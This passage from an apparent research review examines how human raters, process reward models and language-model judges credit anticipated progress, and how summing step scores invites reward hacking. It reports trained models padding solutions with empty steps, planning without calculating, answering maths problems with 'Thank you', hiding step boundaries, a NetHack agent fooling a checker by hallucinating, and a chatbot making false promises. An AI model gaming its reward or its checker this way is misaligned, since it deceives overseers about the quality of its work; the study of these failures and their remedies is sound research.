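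The result suggests that single-turn labels undervalue a move whose benefit comes later. Raters would then be failing to anticipate the benefit, rather than favoring style or misjudging correctness, since a clarifying question asserts little that could be wrong. The evidence is indirect, though, because Zhang and colleagues evaluated systems with simulated users, and a trained model's performance gain doesn't measure how far human raters marked the questions down. Double-turn labels may also help just because they contain more information.

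This finding is compatible with the shopping study. A chatbot that falsely promises 8K resolution tells the user that things will go well, while a clarifying question makes no such promise and may even look like a failure to help. Raters may credit good prospects when a response states them and overlook them when it doesn't. If so, telling raters to be more generous or more sceptical about the future in general wouldn't fix the problem, because either instruction would correct one error and worsen the other. Both teams instead included what happens after a response in the feedback.

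### Whether raters can be steered

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested whether developers can change what people credit. The researchers picked a preference model, such as partial return or regret, and tried to make people's choices fit it better. They did this in three ways:

- They showed people the information needed to apply the model. This requires knowing the true reward, which a developer normally doesn't, so the researchers treat it as a proof of concept.
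- They trained people to follow the model.
- They changed only the wording of the question. This moved people towards either model, but the effect was significant only for particular models in particular settings.

People's choices therefore depend partly on how a researcher asks for them. If training can move people towards judging decisions, as in the regret model, a developer could try to train raters to give scores that are safe to add up. However, the experiments used sequential decision tasks and didn't measure whether people credited apparent progress in text.

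For step labels, training labellers looks more practical than rewording. OpenAI already gave its PRM800K labellers some training. They had to agree with the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 screening questions, and they later received material on common mistakes. The effect of this preparation is unknown because there was no comparison group without it. A useful next step would be to screen labellers on the difference between Great and Okay, because that distinction stops stalling from earning reward.

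Showing people the outcome changed ratings the most. In the shopping study, the average rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell by more than a point on a five-point scale. Developers can't always show the outcome, because the consequences of a reply may be slow, private or hard to simulate.

### An experiment that would isolate anticipation

None of these studies isolates the effect of anticipation on people who rate text for RLHF. The shopping study comes closest, but its participants were also deceived. A better experiment would use only true statements and vary how likely they were to lead to success.

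Maths offers suitable material. Given an equation such as x² + 5x + 6 = 0, a solver can factorise the left side or move the 6 to the other side. Both steps are correct, but one is closer to the answer. On harder problems, the researcher could let a model continue from each step a hundred times and record how often it reached the right answer. That gives an estimated value before the step, V(before), and after it, V(after). An editor would then write each step in a plain and a polished version of equal length, and add some steps with errors. People would rate single steps without seeing the rest of the solution, and the researcher would fit

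score = c + w₁V(before) + w₂V(after) + w₃(polish) + w₄(correctness)

As in the delivery game, a positive w₂ with a w₁ near zero would indicate that the rater credits prospects, and a w₁ equal to −w₂ would indicate that the rater judges decisions. If both weights are near zero, the rater is responding to correctness or polish, and w₃ and w₄ show which. The researcher should also ask a separate group to estimate each solution's chance of success, because raters can credit only the success they foresee, and a model may successfully complete solutions that people would expect to fail.

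Some steps should add nothing, such as restatements of the problem, and some raters should see several of these in a row. If the tenth restatement scores as well as the first, a developer who adds up the scores would reward a model for restating the problem over and over. Half the raters could judge only correctness, while the other half answer OpenAI's question about progress. If anticipation appears in both groups, it would be a habit of the raters and not just a result of following the instructions.

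The shopping study needs a smaller change. The chatbot would give everyone the same accurate advice, but the shop would tell some participants that 90% of its deliveries arrive intact and others that only 50% do. The chatbot has no control over deliveries and says nothing false about them. If participants in the 90% group rate its advice higher before any parcel arrives, they are rewarding it for success they expect.

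## Whether reward models and model judges credit apparent progress

Some developers train process reward models (PRMs) on estimates of future success, so these models' scores are forecasts by design, whereas it takes an experiment to find out whether a human rater's score contains a forecast. Other developers train PRMs on judgements of correctness, or prompt a language model to judge progress. What an AI rater gives credit for therefore depends first on what its developers asked it to estimate, and only then on any habits it picked up from people.

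### Step labels that are forecasts

In *Math-Shepherd*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) wanted to train a process reward model (PRM) without paying people to label steps. They defined the quality of a reasoning step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To measure it, they had a second language model, the completer, finish the solution several times from that step, then checked each final answer against the known one. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, one based on random samples.

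Suppose the completer writes eight continuations and six reach the right answer. The label for the step is then

6 / 8 = 0.75

If a restatement of the problem is inserted after that step, the completer has the same partial solution to work from, so its chance of success and the expected label both stay at about 0.75. Any single label may differ because it comes from only eight samples. With a true chance of 0.75, the completer succeeds five, six or seven times in about 79% of such batches. But ten restatements will get labels that average about 0.75, although none of them advances the solution.

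A PRM that learns these labels well is the accurate forecaster from the earlier three-step example. Its credit is anticipatory by construction, and more samples would make the forecast more precise without changing that.

Shao and colleagues call this label the soft estimate. They trained their PRM on a coarser one, the hard estimate, because it fitted the usual software for training language models. The hard estimate is 1 if any continuation reaches the right answer and 0 if none does, so six successes out of eight count as 1. If each continuation succeeds with probability p, the chance that a step gets a 1 is

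1 − (1 − p)⁸

This probability is 0.90 when p is 0.25, and above 0.9999 when p is 0.75. Hard labels therefore make the problem of empty steps worse, because nearly every harmless step gets a 1 as long as the completer has a fair chance of solving the problem.

The formula also accounts for a drop in agreement that the researchers found when they labelled 160 steps by hand. The hard estimate matched their labels 86% of the time with four continuations per step, but less often with more, which they attributed to false positives. If the completer can recover from a wrong step one time in ten, that step has a 34% chance of getting a 1 with four continuations and a 57% chance with eight.

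The trained PRM scored a correct and an incorrect solution to an exam question about an arithmetic sequence. Both solutions begin by naming the common difference d, and this step got 0.99 in each. The later steps that the paper prints from the correct solution, including the final answer, got between 0.85 and 0.93. In the incorrect solution, the score fell to 0.53 at an early mistake and to 0.38 by the end. The lower scores after the mistake were justified, and naming a variable is a sensible way to begin. Still, the highest-scoring step printed from the correct solution was the one with the least mathematics.

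### Labels for correctness and for change

A PRM can also learn whether a step is correct, regardless of how likely it is to lead to the right answer. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes PRMs trained on value from PRMs trained on correctness. The human step labels in OpenAI's PRM800K mainly record correctness, although the labellers also considered progress.

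How the developer treats the neutral labels largely determines whether a PRM trained on PRM800K gives full marks to a useless restatement. Shao and colleagues found little difference between training with a neutral class and training with only two classes. But they used the PRM to choose between finished solutions and judged each solution by its lowest-scoring step. An extra step with a high score can't raise the minimum, so this test would not show whether a PRM overvalues empty steps.

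Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on PRM800K and published its scores for one nine-step response. The response's first three steps are thinking about the problem, and the other six are an attempt to solve it. The thinking steps scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The best solution step scored 0.90, and four had negative scores because the attempt contained mistakes. Cheng and colleagues report that models trained on the sum of such scores learned to think without solving the problem.

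The example shows that training a PRM on human labels doesn't prevent it from scoring preliminaries as high as real work. It doesn't show that the PRM misjudged anything, because OpenAI's instructions let labellers rate a sensible first move "Great", so high scores for an opening may be consistent with the labels. The example is also a single response, which the researchers picked to illustrate their argument.

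This PRM was good by the usual measure. When it chose among 1,024 candidate answers to each question in a standard maths test, it picked a correct one 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for taking the most common answer. Choosing well requires a PRM to detect mistakes, but not unnecessary steps.

Some developers instead label each step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. Liu and colleagues describe one method that scores steps by their advantage and another, StepWiser, that scores a passage by the relative change in the success rate. Under either method, a step that only restates what came before earns no credit. Liu and colleagues also describe two PRMs, BiRM and DuaShepherd, that give separate scores for a step's correctness and its potential to lead to the right answer, so a developer can see which of the two accounts for a high score.

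### A language model as judge of a dungeon game

The most direct evidence on language models as raters of behaviour comes from NetHack, a video game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and looks for the way down. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had Meta's language model Llama 2 compare about 500,000 pairs of the game's short messages, such as "The door opens." They fitted a reward model to its choices by the standard comparison method, then trained a separate agent to maximise that reward.

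Llama 2's standing instruction was to judge "good gameplaying and progress", and the default prompt added a preference for agents that raise their score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs.

Some of the highest-scoring messages were about real achievements, such as killing a monster or descending to the next level. Others were about an open door, a boulder pushed aside or a hidden passage, which are valuable mostly for what may come next. Klissarov and colleagues call rewards for the second kind anticipatory and say they bring the reward conceptually closer to a value function. They also compare them with the human rewards that Thomaz and Breazeal recorded, but the value function seems the better comparison, since the trainers in that study were directing the learner's attention.

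The researchers considered this anticipation a strength, because an agent learns faster when it is rewarded for opening the door instead of having to wait for the treasure. An agent trained only on the judge's reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the game score itself.

But the judge also credited events that only resemble progress. When the researchers told it to prefer agents that collect gold, the messages that rose most in its ranking included "In what direction?", a prompt that appears before anything has happened, and "The door resists!", which means the door is still shut. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the door message rose because there might be gold behind the door. In another case, the judge preferred a message about a staircase and a helmet to one about solid stone, partly because a staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon. But the message read "There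 is a staircase up here", which in NetHack means a staircase leading up.

The reward model scores one message at a time, so by itself it would pay the same for the tenth opening of a door as for the first. Klissarov and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each reward by N³, where N counts how often the message has appeared in the episode. If the first appearance counts as 1, the second earns an eighth of the full reward and the third a twenty-seventh. Repeating one message forever then earns at most

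1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + … ≈ 1.20

times the first reward, so no single message can sustain a loop.

When the researchers removed this correction, the agent fell into never-ending loops. The judge favoured interacting with armour and weapons, which is ordinarily good play, but the agent's controls didn't allow it to use them, so it kept attempting things it could never achieve. The researchers had collected all the judgements before training, so the judge got no feedback when the success it predicted never came.

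Besides anticipation, the researchers' noise filter probably contributed to the looping. It set every reward below the median to zero, which removed the penalties for blunders such as attacking the agent's own pet. Knox and Stone had traced loops to mostly positive rewards, and this filter makes rewards mostly positive whatever the judge prefers. The experiment removed only the division by N³, so it can't separate the effect of the judge's forecasts from that of the missing penalties.

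Klissarov and colleagues saw a second unintended behaviour in a task where the agent had to find a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. Agents trained on both the judge's reward and the task's own reward succeeded about 30% of the time, but they almost never left the first level. They had learned to kill a particular monster, eat its hallucinogenic corpse and wait until another monster looked like the oracle, which the game's checker counted as finding it. Agents trained on the task reward alone never learned to do this.

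This was a flaw in the checker, not anticipatory credit, although the judge's reward helped the agent survive long enough to exploit it. The researchers call it misalignment by composition because neither reward produced the behaviour alone. When they reworded the judge's prompt but kept almost the same meaning, the agent went down into the dungeon to look for the oracle, as intended. A developer who compared the two prompts or read the judge's answers could easily have missed this difference.

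### Scores that behave like values

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, gave language models pairs of moments from web tasks, the word puzzle Wordle, NetHack and a simulated robot arm, and asked which moment showed more progress towards a goal. As before, they turned the choices into a reward. They then measured how closely that reward resembled a value function.

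They then compared this reward with the value function of an agent at different stages of its training. In three domains, the agent's value function became more like the judge's reward as the agent improved, and the judge's reward tracked value more closely than the environment's own reward did. For Wordle, the researchers could program a nearly optimal player and estimate its values directly, and the judge's reward correlated almost perfectly with those values.

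The form of the question largely explains this result. If a judge is consistent in choosing which of two unrelated moments is further along, its answers rank moments by how close they are to success. It has no way to subtract the prospects the agent already had. In the delivery game, by contrast, people compared short stretches of driving, and they subtracted about half of the starting value.

Klissarov and colleagues used these value-like scores directly as the reward. In a small grid world, their agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The judge's reward was concentrated on the key and the door, and the agent learned the task in a fraction of the steps needed by an agent rewarded only at the goal. So a value-like reward doesn't always create a loop that a learner finds.

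NetHack was harder. To avoid counting repeated messages, the researchers showed the judge two sequences of events instead of two moments and told it to avoid sequences with repetition. This worked about as well as the count, but performance collapsed when the judge gave all its preferences before training instead of judging the agent's behaviour as it changed. Performance was equally poor when the reward depended only on the current observation, because a single observation doesn't show whether the same thing has happened before.

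A PRM for reasoning usually receives the earlier steps as input, so it has enough information to recognise a tenth restatement. Monte Carlo labels don't train it to use that information, because the chance of success is the same after the tenth restatement as after the first.

### What tests of PRMs measure

Most tests of process reward models (PRMs) measure whether they can find mistakes. ProcessBench, a widely used benchmark, consists of solutions in which the first error is marked. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) follows the benchmark's convention of treating every step before that error as correct and every step after it as incorrect. A step that adds nothing therefore counts as correct if it comes before the error, and a PRM is not penalized for scoring it at 0.99.

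VisualProcessBench, which covers problems with images, has a neutral label for steps, but *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) notes that the benchmark's protocol ignores neutral steps when computing results. The scores a PRM gives those steps therefore don't affect its result.

The same paper proposes a way to make PRMs more cautious. Its PRM estimates both a score μ and how reliable that score is, from which it derives a measure of uncertainty σ, and the final score is

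μ − 0.5σ

For a step with μ = 0.75 and σ = 0.15, this gives about 0.68. The adjustment should help with steps that look right but may be wrong. It would do little about restatements, because they are plainly correct and a well-trained PRM can score them with little uncertainty.

*PRMBench* (2025) comes closest to testing for empty work. It requires a PRM to judge every step twice, once for validity and once for redundancy, so a PRM that gives high scores to every true step would do badly on redundancy. An extension covers 5,504 problems in physics, chemistry and biology, whose solutions average about seven steps and between two and three errors.

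*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* introduces labels that emphasise how far a step moves a model towards the correct answer. On *PRMBench*, PRMs trained on a version of these labels scored 21.87% higher than PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, and 11.03% higher than PRMs trained on PAV labels, which are based on the advantage. The PRMs trained on PAV labels therefore scored roughly 10% higher than those trained on Monte Carlo labels.

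We would expect this if PRMs learn to credit a solution's position from Monte Carlo labels and to credit movement from the other two. The paper attributes the gains partly to less redundant judgements. But the figures are for the overall score, which combines redundancy with many kinds of error, and the largest gains were in soundness, a category about logical consistency. A PRM could improve that much without getting better at recognising padding.

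Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy at telling good work from bad on a benchmark may not predict how it performs when a developer uses it to choose answers, guide a search or train a model. Developers who plan to add step scores together would learn more from a separate score for redundant steps.

Surface features can raise scores too. Klissarov and colleagues' NetHack judge tended to prefer longer messages, and Liu and colleagues describe length bias in PRMs as pervasive. CoLD, one method they review, tries to remove this bias by penalizing length and training a second component to estimate the bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a PRM that rewards plausible-looking steps may teach a model to sound correct while becoming less reliable. According to the studies that Liu and colleagues review, a model can also satisfy a judge's written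 criteria without doing better work overall.

Length bias and anticipatory credit need different remedies, even though both reward padding. A length penalty might stop a PRM from preferring a long restatement to a short one, but it would not stop a value PRM from giving 0.75 to each of ten short restatements.

### Labels, prompts and human data

Training labels are the best-established reason that reward models credit promising work. No person rated the steps that *Math-Shepherd* learned from, so a human preference for promising work could not have affected the labels. The labels credit promising steps because their designers defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer.

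A simple test would distinguish the kinds of label by inserting the same true but useless restatement into two error-free solutions. The completer would finish one correctly 90% of the time and the other, on a much harder problem, only 5% of the time. PRMs that had learned their labels perfectly would score the restatement as follows.

| What the PRM learned to estimate | After the promising start | After the unpromising start |
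|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (soft label) | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Chance that any of eight continuations succeeds (hard label) | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Correctness, with neutral steps counted as correct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Change in the chance of success | 0 | 0 |

A fair comparison of labels would require the same starting model, solutions and amount of training for every PRM. Shao and colleagues found that their automatic labels produced a better PRM than PRM800K did, but their dataset was four times as large and came from models more like the ones they tested, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

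Prompts clearly affect what model judges prefer. In the NetHack study, the same Llama 2 ranked the same messages differently when Klissarov and colleagues told it to prefer gold, descent or combat. Messages about attacking the agent's pet were among the lowest-ranked under the default prompt, but the question of whether to attack the little dog was among the messages that rose most under the combat prompt.

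It is less clear whether a judge would credit prospects without being asked to. One version of the prompt left out all hints about good play, and the resulting agent still did well, so the model could identify promising events without them. But that prompt still told the model to judge progress. A better test would ask only whether an event had already achieved something. If the judge still favoured "In what direction?" over an equally uneventful message, the instruction to judge progress could not be the whole explanation.

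The evidence is weakest for the idea that judges inherit this tendency from human data. Klissarov and colleagues point out that their judge learned from human writing and then from human preferences, and they find its rewards similar to people's. But the rewards could also be similar because both the judge and people know that doors lead to rooms, and so can predict that opening one will help. A judge needs this kind of knowledge to anticipate anything. An older model, FLAN-T5, seems to have lacked it, since it described NetHack as a first-person shooter when the researchers asked about the game.

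A researcher could test whether human preferences add to the habit by giving a language model the same prompt before and after it is trained on those preferences. The test should use events that are equally successful so far but differ in their prospects. If the model favors promising events just as strongly before that training, the preference must come from the prompt or from what the model learned by predicting text. If the preference is stronger afterward, human raters have probably passed on some of their optimism, and a developer who uses the model to judge another model's work would be training on that optimism a second time.

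## What happens when scores for reasoning steps are added up

A process reward model (PRM) can give useless steps high scores and still be good at picking the best of many finished solutions. The scores become risky when a developer trains a model to increase their sum. Two teams did this with PRMs whose labels came from very different sources, and the models they trained this way both got worse at maths.

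### A PRM trained on automatic labels

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A correct final answer earned 5, and each step also earned up to 1, its score from a process reward model (PRM). The PRM had learned from automatic *Math-Shepherd*-style labels, which count a step as correct if any of eight continuations reaches the right answer.

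Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the problems in MATH, a test set of competition problems. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.6%. When the researchers added the step scores, accuracy fell to 11.2% after the first of five passes through the training data, and it fell further in later passes. A reward model that scored only the complete solution left accuracy at 30.6%, so adding a learned reward was not enough to cause the drop.

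The model had learned to write many short steps. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97. Much later, it wrote steps consisting of an emoji (0.20) or the words "Step nothing" (0.13). The return for this solution was 146.42. Since a step can score at most 1 and a correct answer adds 5, it must have had more than 140 steps.

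The PRM scored the opening steps too high. It gave the emoji and "Step nothing" low scores, but these were still positive, so each such step added to the total. A hundred steps at 0.12 add 12, more than twice the reward for a correct answer. A PRM that was better at recognising nonsense, and scored it 0.05, would have reduced the gain from repeating these steps but not eliminated it.

Gao and colleagues checked this explanation by editing a correct solution to a word problem about baseball cards. They added lines such as "Step done" at the end, or repeated a step from the middle. The edited solutions had far higher returns than the original.

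Rescaling the scores to a standard range only delayed the drop in accuracy. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five, so a developer who looked only at the early results would have seen little wrong.

### A PRM trained on human labels

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using a PRM trained on PRM800K, OpenAI's dataset of human labels for reasoning steps. Their PRM could give negative scores, so a longer solution did not always earn more. The model instead raised its total score by planning solutions without carrying them out.

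The nine-step response mentioned earlier, with three thinking steps and six solution steps, shows how this happens. With a discount factor of γ = 1, training credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step to the end:

| Step | PRM score | Sum of scores from here on |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 |
| Thinking 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 |
| Thinking 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Solution 1 | 0.90 | −0.17 |
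| Solution 2 | −0.53 | −1.07 |
| Solution 3 | 0.70 | −0.54 |
| Solution 4 | −0.70 | −1.24 |
| Solution 5 | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| Solution 6 | −0.32 | −0.32 |

All three thinking steps have positive sums, and all six solution steps have negative ones, including the two that the PRM scored at 0.90 and 0.70. Training therefore makes the thinking steps more likely and the solution steps less likely. If the model had stopped after the third step, it would have received 0.97 + 0.75 + 0.99 = 2.71, more than the 2.54 it received by attempting a solution.

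Training on these sums collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 39.5% before training. Also rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. In one typical response, to a problem asking for the value of a sum of trigonometric terms, the model wrote seven steps with headings and named useful identities. In the last step it said it would add the results, but it never calculated anything.

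### What the shared failure says about the cause

The failure also occurred with human labels, which is evidence against automatic labels being the cause. But the two experiments also differed in the model, the range of the scores and the training algorithm, so comparing them can't identify the cause by itself. The better evidence is that the early collapse disappeared in both experiments when each team kept its PRM and changed only how the scores were combined.

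A third kind of score led to a similar result. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) rewarded each step of a solution according to how often they estimated a strong second model could solve the problem from there. The model they trained learned only to rephrase the question. A strong model can solve the problem just as well after a restatement as before it, so the restatement earned a high score.

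The labels still influenced what the models wrote. Gao and colleagues' model produced empty lines, while Cheng and colleagues' model produced sensible plans, the kind of opening that OpenAI's labellers could rate "Great". Better labels could also have stopped useless steps from raising the total score, if they had led the PRM to score those steps at zero or below. Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM to sort steps into only two classes, so it had no separate score for steps that were correct but useless.

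### How idle steps outweigh a correct answer

Developers usually give step scores a small weight so that the correct answer matters most. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, the weight is 0.1, and the PRM gives an idle step 0.9. Each idle step then earns 0.09, so it takes twelve to earn more than the correct answer (12 × 0.09 = 1.08). With Gao and colleagues' weights, six are enough, because 6 × 0.9 = 5.4.

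Increasing the reward for a correct answer only raises the number of idle steps the model needs to make up for losing that reward. If a correct answer earns 10 instead of 1, the model needs 112 idle steps.

In principle, the model could pad until it nears the length limit and then solve the problem, but this is unlikely in practice. Idle steps use up space that the model needs for its working, and a long run of nonsense is a poor starting point for a calculation. Training also compares whole solutions. If a wrong solution has twelve more idle steps than a correct one, it earns the higher return, and training makes solutions like it more likely. The model can lose its ability to solve problems long before it learns to combine padding with correct answers.

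### A loop in which no text repeats

Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle earned extra reward by returning to places it had already been. A language model can't do this, because each step lengthens the text and creates a new state. Step scores still cause the same trouble. The theory of shaping rewards explains why, although its theorems were not about language models, so applying them to text is an inference.

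Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be the weighted scores of the steps, and let sₖ be the text after k steps. Define the potential of a text as the total reward so far:

Φ(sₖ) = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ, with Φ(s₀) = 0

This is a proper potential, because the text after k steps contains all the earlier steps and therefore determines their scores. At γ = 1, the score for each step is the change in this potential:

rₖ = Φ(sₖ) − Φ(sₖ₋₁)

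For a discount factor below 1, the same result follows from setting Φ(sₖ) = (Φ(sₖ₋₁) + rₖ) / γ. So any step scores, including those that ruined Gao and colleagues' model, have the form that Ng, Harada and Russell proved safe. The bicycle's rewards did not have this form, because a place can have only one potential, and the total rose each time the bicycle came back to the same place.

If the form is right, the fault must lie in another condition of the theorem, the one about how episodes end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, calculated what the extra rewards add up to over an episode of N steps:

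return with shaping = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every solution to a given problem, so it can't affect which solution is best. The learner's actions determine where the episode ends, so the final potential Φ(s_N) can change which solution is best.

In an example from Grześ, one ending is worth 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and another is worth 100 and has a potential of 10. The learner receives 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so it prefers the worthless ending whenever γ is above about 0.1.

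For step scores with γ = 1, the final potential is the sum of all the scores. Take a correct solution with three steps and a wrong one with fifteen, and let every step earn 0.09. Their returns are

correct: 1 + 3 × 0.09 = 1.27

wrong: 0 + 15 × 0.09 = 1.35

A solution never returns to an earlier state, but padding still raises its score because the padded and unpadded solutions end in states with different potentials. In the bicycle example, the learner gains reward by going around a circuit. In text, it gains reward by taking a longer path to a different ending, and each added idle step raises that ending's potential.

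As with rewards for changes in the score, the guarantee returns if every ending has a potential of zero. (With γ = 1, any constant will do if all endings share it.) For step scores, this means taking back the whole total at the end, which leaves only the reward for the answer. From any point in a solution, the remaining return is then

reward for the answer − Φ(sₖ)

and Φ(sₖ) depends only on text the model has already written, so it can't make one continuation better than another.

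Grześ also counts it as an ending when a developer cuts an episode short. Cheng and colleagues, for example, stopped responses at 8,192 tokens. If a developer takes back the step rewards when the model answers but not when it reaches the length limit, the model can keep them by never answering.

Other work on shaping supports this account. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general condition that whatever remains at the end of an episode must not depend on the learner's actions. It adds that single steps around a cycle may still earn positive rewards under a safe scheme, so a developer has to check the sum to find a loop. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a related problem from outside language models. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues found how to convert any reward that depends only on the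 current situation and action into a potential-based one, but Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion can change the best policy.

### Clipping the scores

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets anything above zero to zero:

reward for step k = min(scoreₖ − η, 0)

With η = 0.8, a step that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0, and "Step nothing", which scores 0.13, gets −0.67. No step can get a positive reward, so adding steps can't increase the model's total reward.

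Clip does not penalize idle steps that score above the threshold. It also shares a weakness with Knox and Stone's purely negative rewards, which encourage a learner to end the episode quickly. A long, difficult solution has more steps that might score below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and a correct answer earns 5, eight necessary but unfamiliar steps that each score 0.15 would lose 5.2 in total, so the model would get more reward from a short wrong answer.

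### Subtracting the next score

Delta pays for differences between neighbouring scores, which makes it look like potential-based shaping. But the difference has the opposite sign. Shaping rewards a step for raising the score above the previous one, whereas Delta takes the current score and subtracts the next one. For a solution with K steps, the rewards are

scoreₖ − scoreₖ₊₁ for every step before the last two

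scoreₖ for the second-to-last step

0 for the last step, which earns only the reward for a correct answer

If the steps of a solution score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95, shaping would give a reward of +0.2 for the improvement from the first step to the second. Delta gives 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 at the first step, 0.7 at the second and 0 at the third, for a total of 0.5, which is the first step's score. In general, all the scores after the first cancel, so padding the middle of a solution doesn't change the total.

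A learner isn't trained on that total at every step, however. PPO credits a step with the rewards that come from that step onwards, and Gao and colleagues prove that under Delta these add up to

scoreₖ + reward for a correct answer

for every step except the last, when the step scores have a weight of 1. Each score therefore affects only the step that earned it, while the reward for the answer affects all of them. This is close to the division of labour in MONA, where an overseer approves one step at a time, except that Delta also lets the final result reach back to earlier steps.

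The reversed sign leaves a small incentive to delay. Suppose a correct answer is worth 5, and the model has written the steps that scored 0.5 and 0.7. It can finish correctly now, or first write one idle step that would also score 0.7.

| | Finish now | Write an idle step, then finish |
|---|---|---|
| Total from the start | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Rewards that come after the choice | 5.0 | 5.7 |

The totals match because the idle step's 0.7 is also deducted from the previous step's reward. But that deduction comes before the model chooses to idle, so PPO doesn't count it against that choice. Ordinary shaping avoids the problem by applying both the reward and the deduction after the choice, so an idle step gets 0.7 − 0.7 = 0. Delta's weakness follows from its formula, but Gao and colleagues' runs with Delta were stable, perhaps because the incentive was small next to the reward for a correct answer.

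The table below shows their results with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The first column of figures shows accuracy when the model always picks its most probable next token, and the second when it samples at random.

| Reward for correct answers plus | Most probable tokens | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Clip, then Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

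Both remedies prevented the collapse, but using a PRM added little accuracy. Compared with rewarding correct answers alone, a PRM with Clip and Delta combined changed the accuracy of six models on MATH by −0.4 to +0.9 percentage points when they always chose the most probable token. When they sampled tokens randomly, all six improved, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Differences this small might not reappear if the training runs were repeated.

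Gao and colleagues also tested two simpler methods on their edited solutions, dividing the scores by the number of steps and subtracting a penalty for length. Both could still favour repetitive solutions over the original. Averaging doesn't prevent this if the repeated text scores better than the rest of the solution, because each repetition then raises the average.

### Keeping only the lowest score

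Cheng and colleagues scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step instead of adding up the scores of all its steps. They borrowed the idea from the way developers use PRMs to choose between finished solutions. In training, the lowest score goes to the worst step and every step that led up to it, and later steps get zero.

To fit this into ordinary training software, they still added up rewards but weighted them so that the lowest dominated:

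weighted rewardᵢ = rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / [e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T)]

The setting T, which was set to 0.1, controls how closely the sum of the weighted rewards approximates the lowest step score. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the weighted rewards add up to about 0.201. Ten more steps at 0.9 raise that total only to about 0.208, but would add 9.0 to an ordinary sum.

The change had a large effect. With the same PRM and no reward for correct answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 39.5% to 49.3% on average across the five benchmarks. Rewarding only correct answers gave 48.3%, and the PRM run reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% as many training steps. Combining the PRM with known answers for a tenth of the problems gave an average of 53.3%.

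The 5-point lead over correct answers alone is less reliable than it looks, because 4.5 of those points come from one benchmark, AMC23, where the model scored 82.5% instead of 60.0%. Cheng and colleagues also reported the best saved version from each run, which hides any later decline. Still, the combination led on all three models they trained, by 2.7 to 5 points.

When the PRM was the only source of reward, the number of correct answers fell sharply later in training, at about step 270, while the PRM's reward rose. The model had begun to reply to maths problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, whether or not anything follows, so it gave these openings high scores. Every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually failed, most often in this way.

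Taking the minimum makes such a failure more likely because an extra step can only lower a solution's value or leave it unchanged, so the safest solution is one harmless sentence. Adding up positive scores had rewarded every extra step. The researchers had therefore replaced an incentive to write too much with one to write too little, although the new incentive took far longer to do damage.

They found a related fault in how they compared responses with one another. Training subtracts a baseline from each response's score to judge whether it did better than usual, and one version of this baseline penalised responses with more steps. The PRM recognised steps by the blank lines between them, so the model learned to write its whole solution without a blank line, which made it count as a single step.

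Known answers for a tenth of the problems kept the main run stable, but training Qwen2.5-7B still collapsed in a different way when the researchers doubled the weight of the PRM's scores. At step 361, some long and highly repetitive responses began to end in correct answers. The answer checker approved them, which rewarded the repetition along with the answer, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving these responses no reward did little to help, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words that the repetition detector missed. This collapse did not involve summing step scores, so developers who stop summing them should still watch for repetition.

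### Paying for progress under a second model

Setlur and colleagues paid for changes in the chance of success. They kept the reward for a correct answer and added a reward for each step's progress, which they measured with a second model called the prover. If μ is the prover and Q^μ is its chance of solving the problem from a given point, a step earns

progress = Q^μ(after the step) − Q^μ(before the step)

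This is the step's advantage under the prover. A restatement that leaves the prover's chance of success at 0.7 gets zero reward, and a mistake gets a negative reward even if the solution still looks promising. The measure also helps when a developer uses a PRM to decide which partial solutions to continue. In one illustration, one step lowers a strong solution's chance of success by 0.05 and another raises a weak solution's chance by 0.20. Ranking by the chance of success keeps the harmful step, because its solution is still the more promising one, and discards the useful step.

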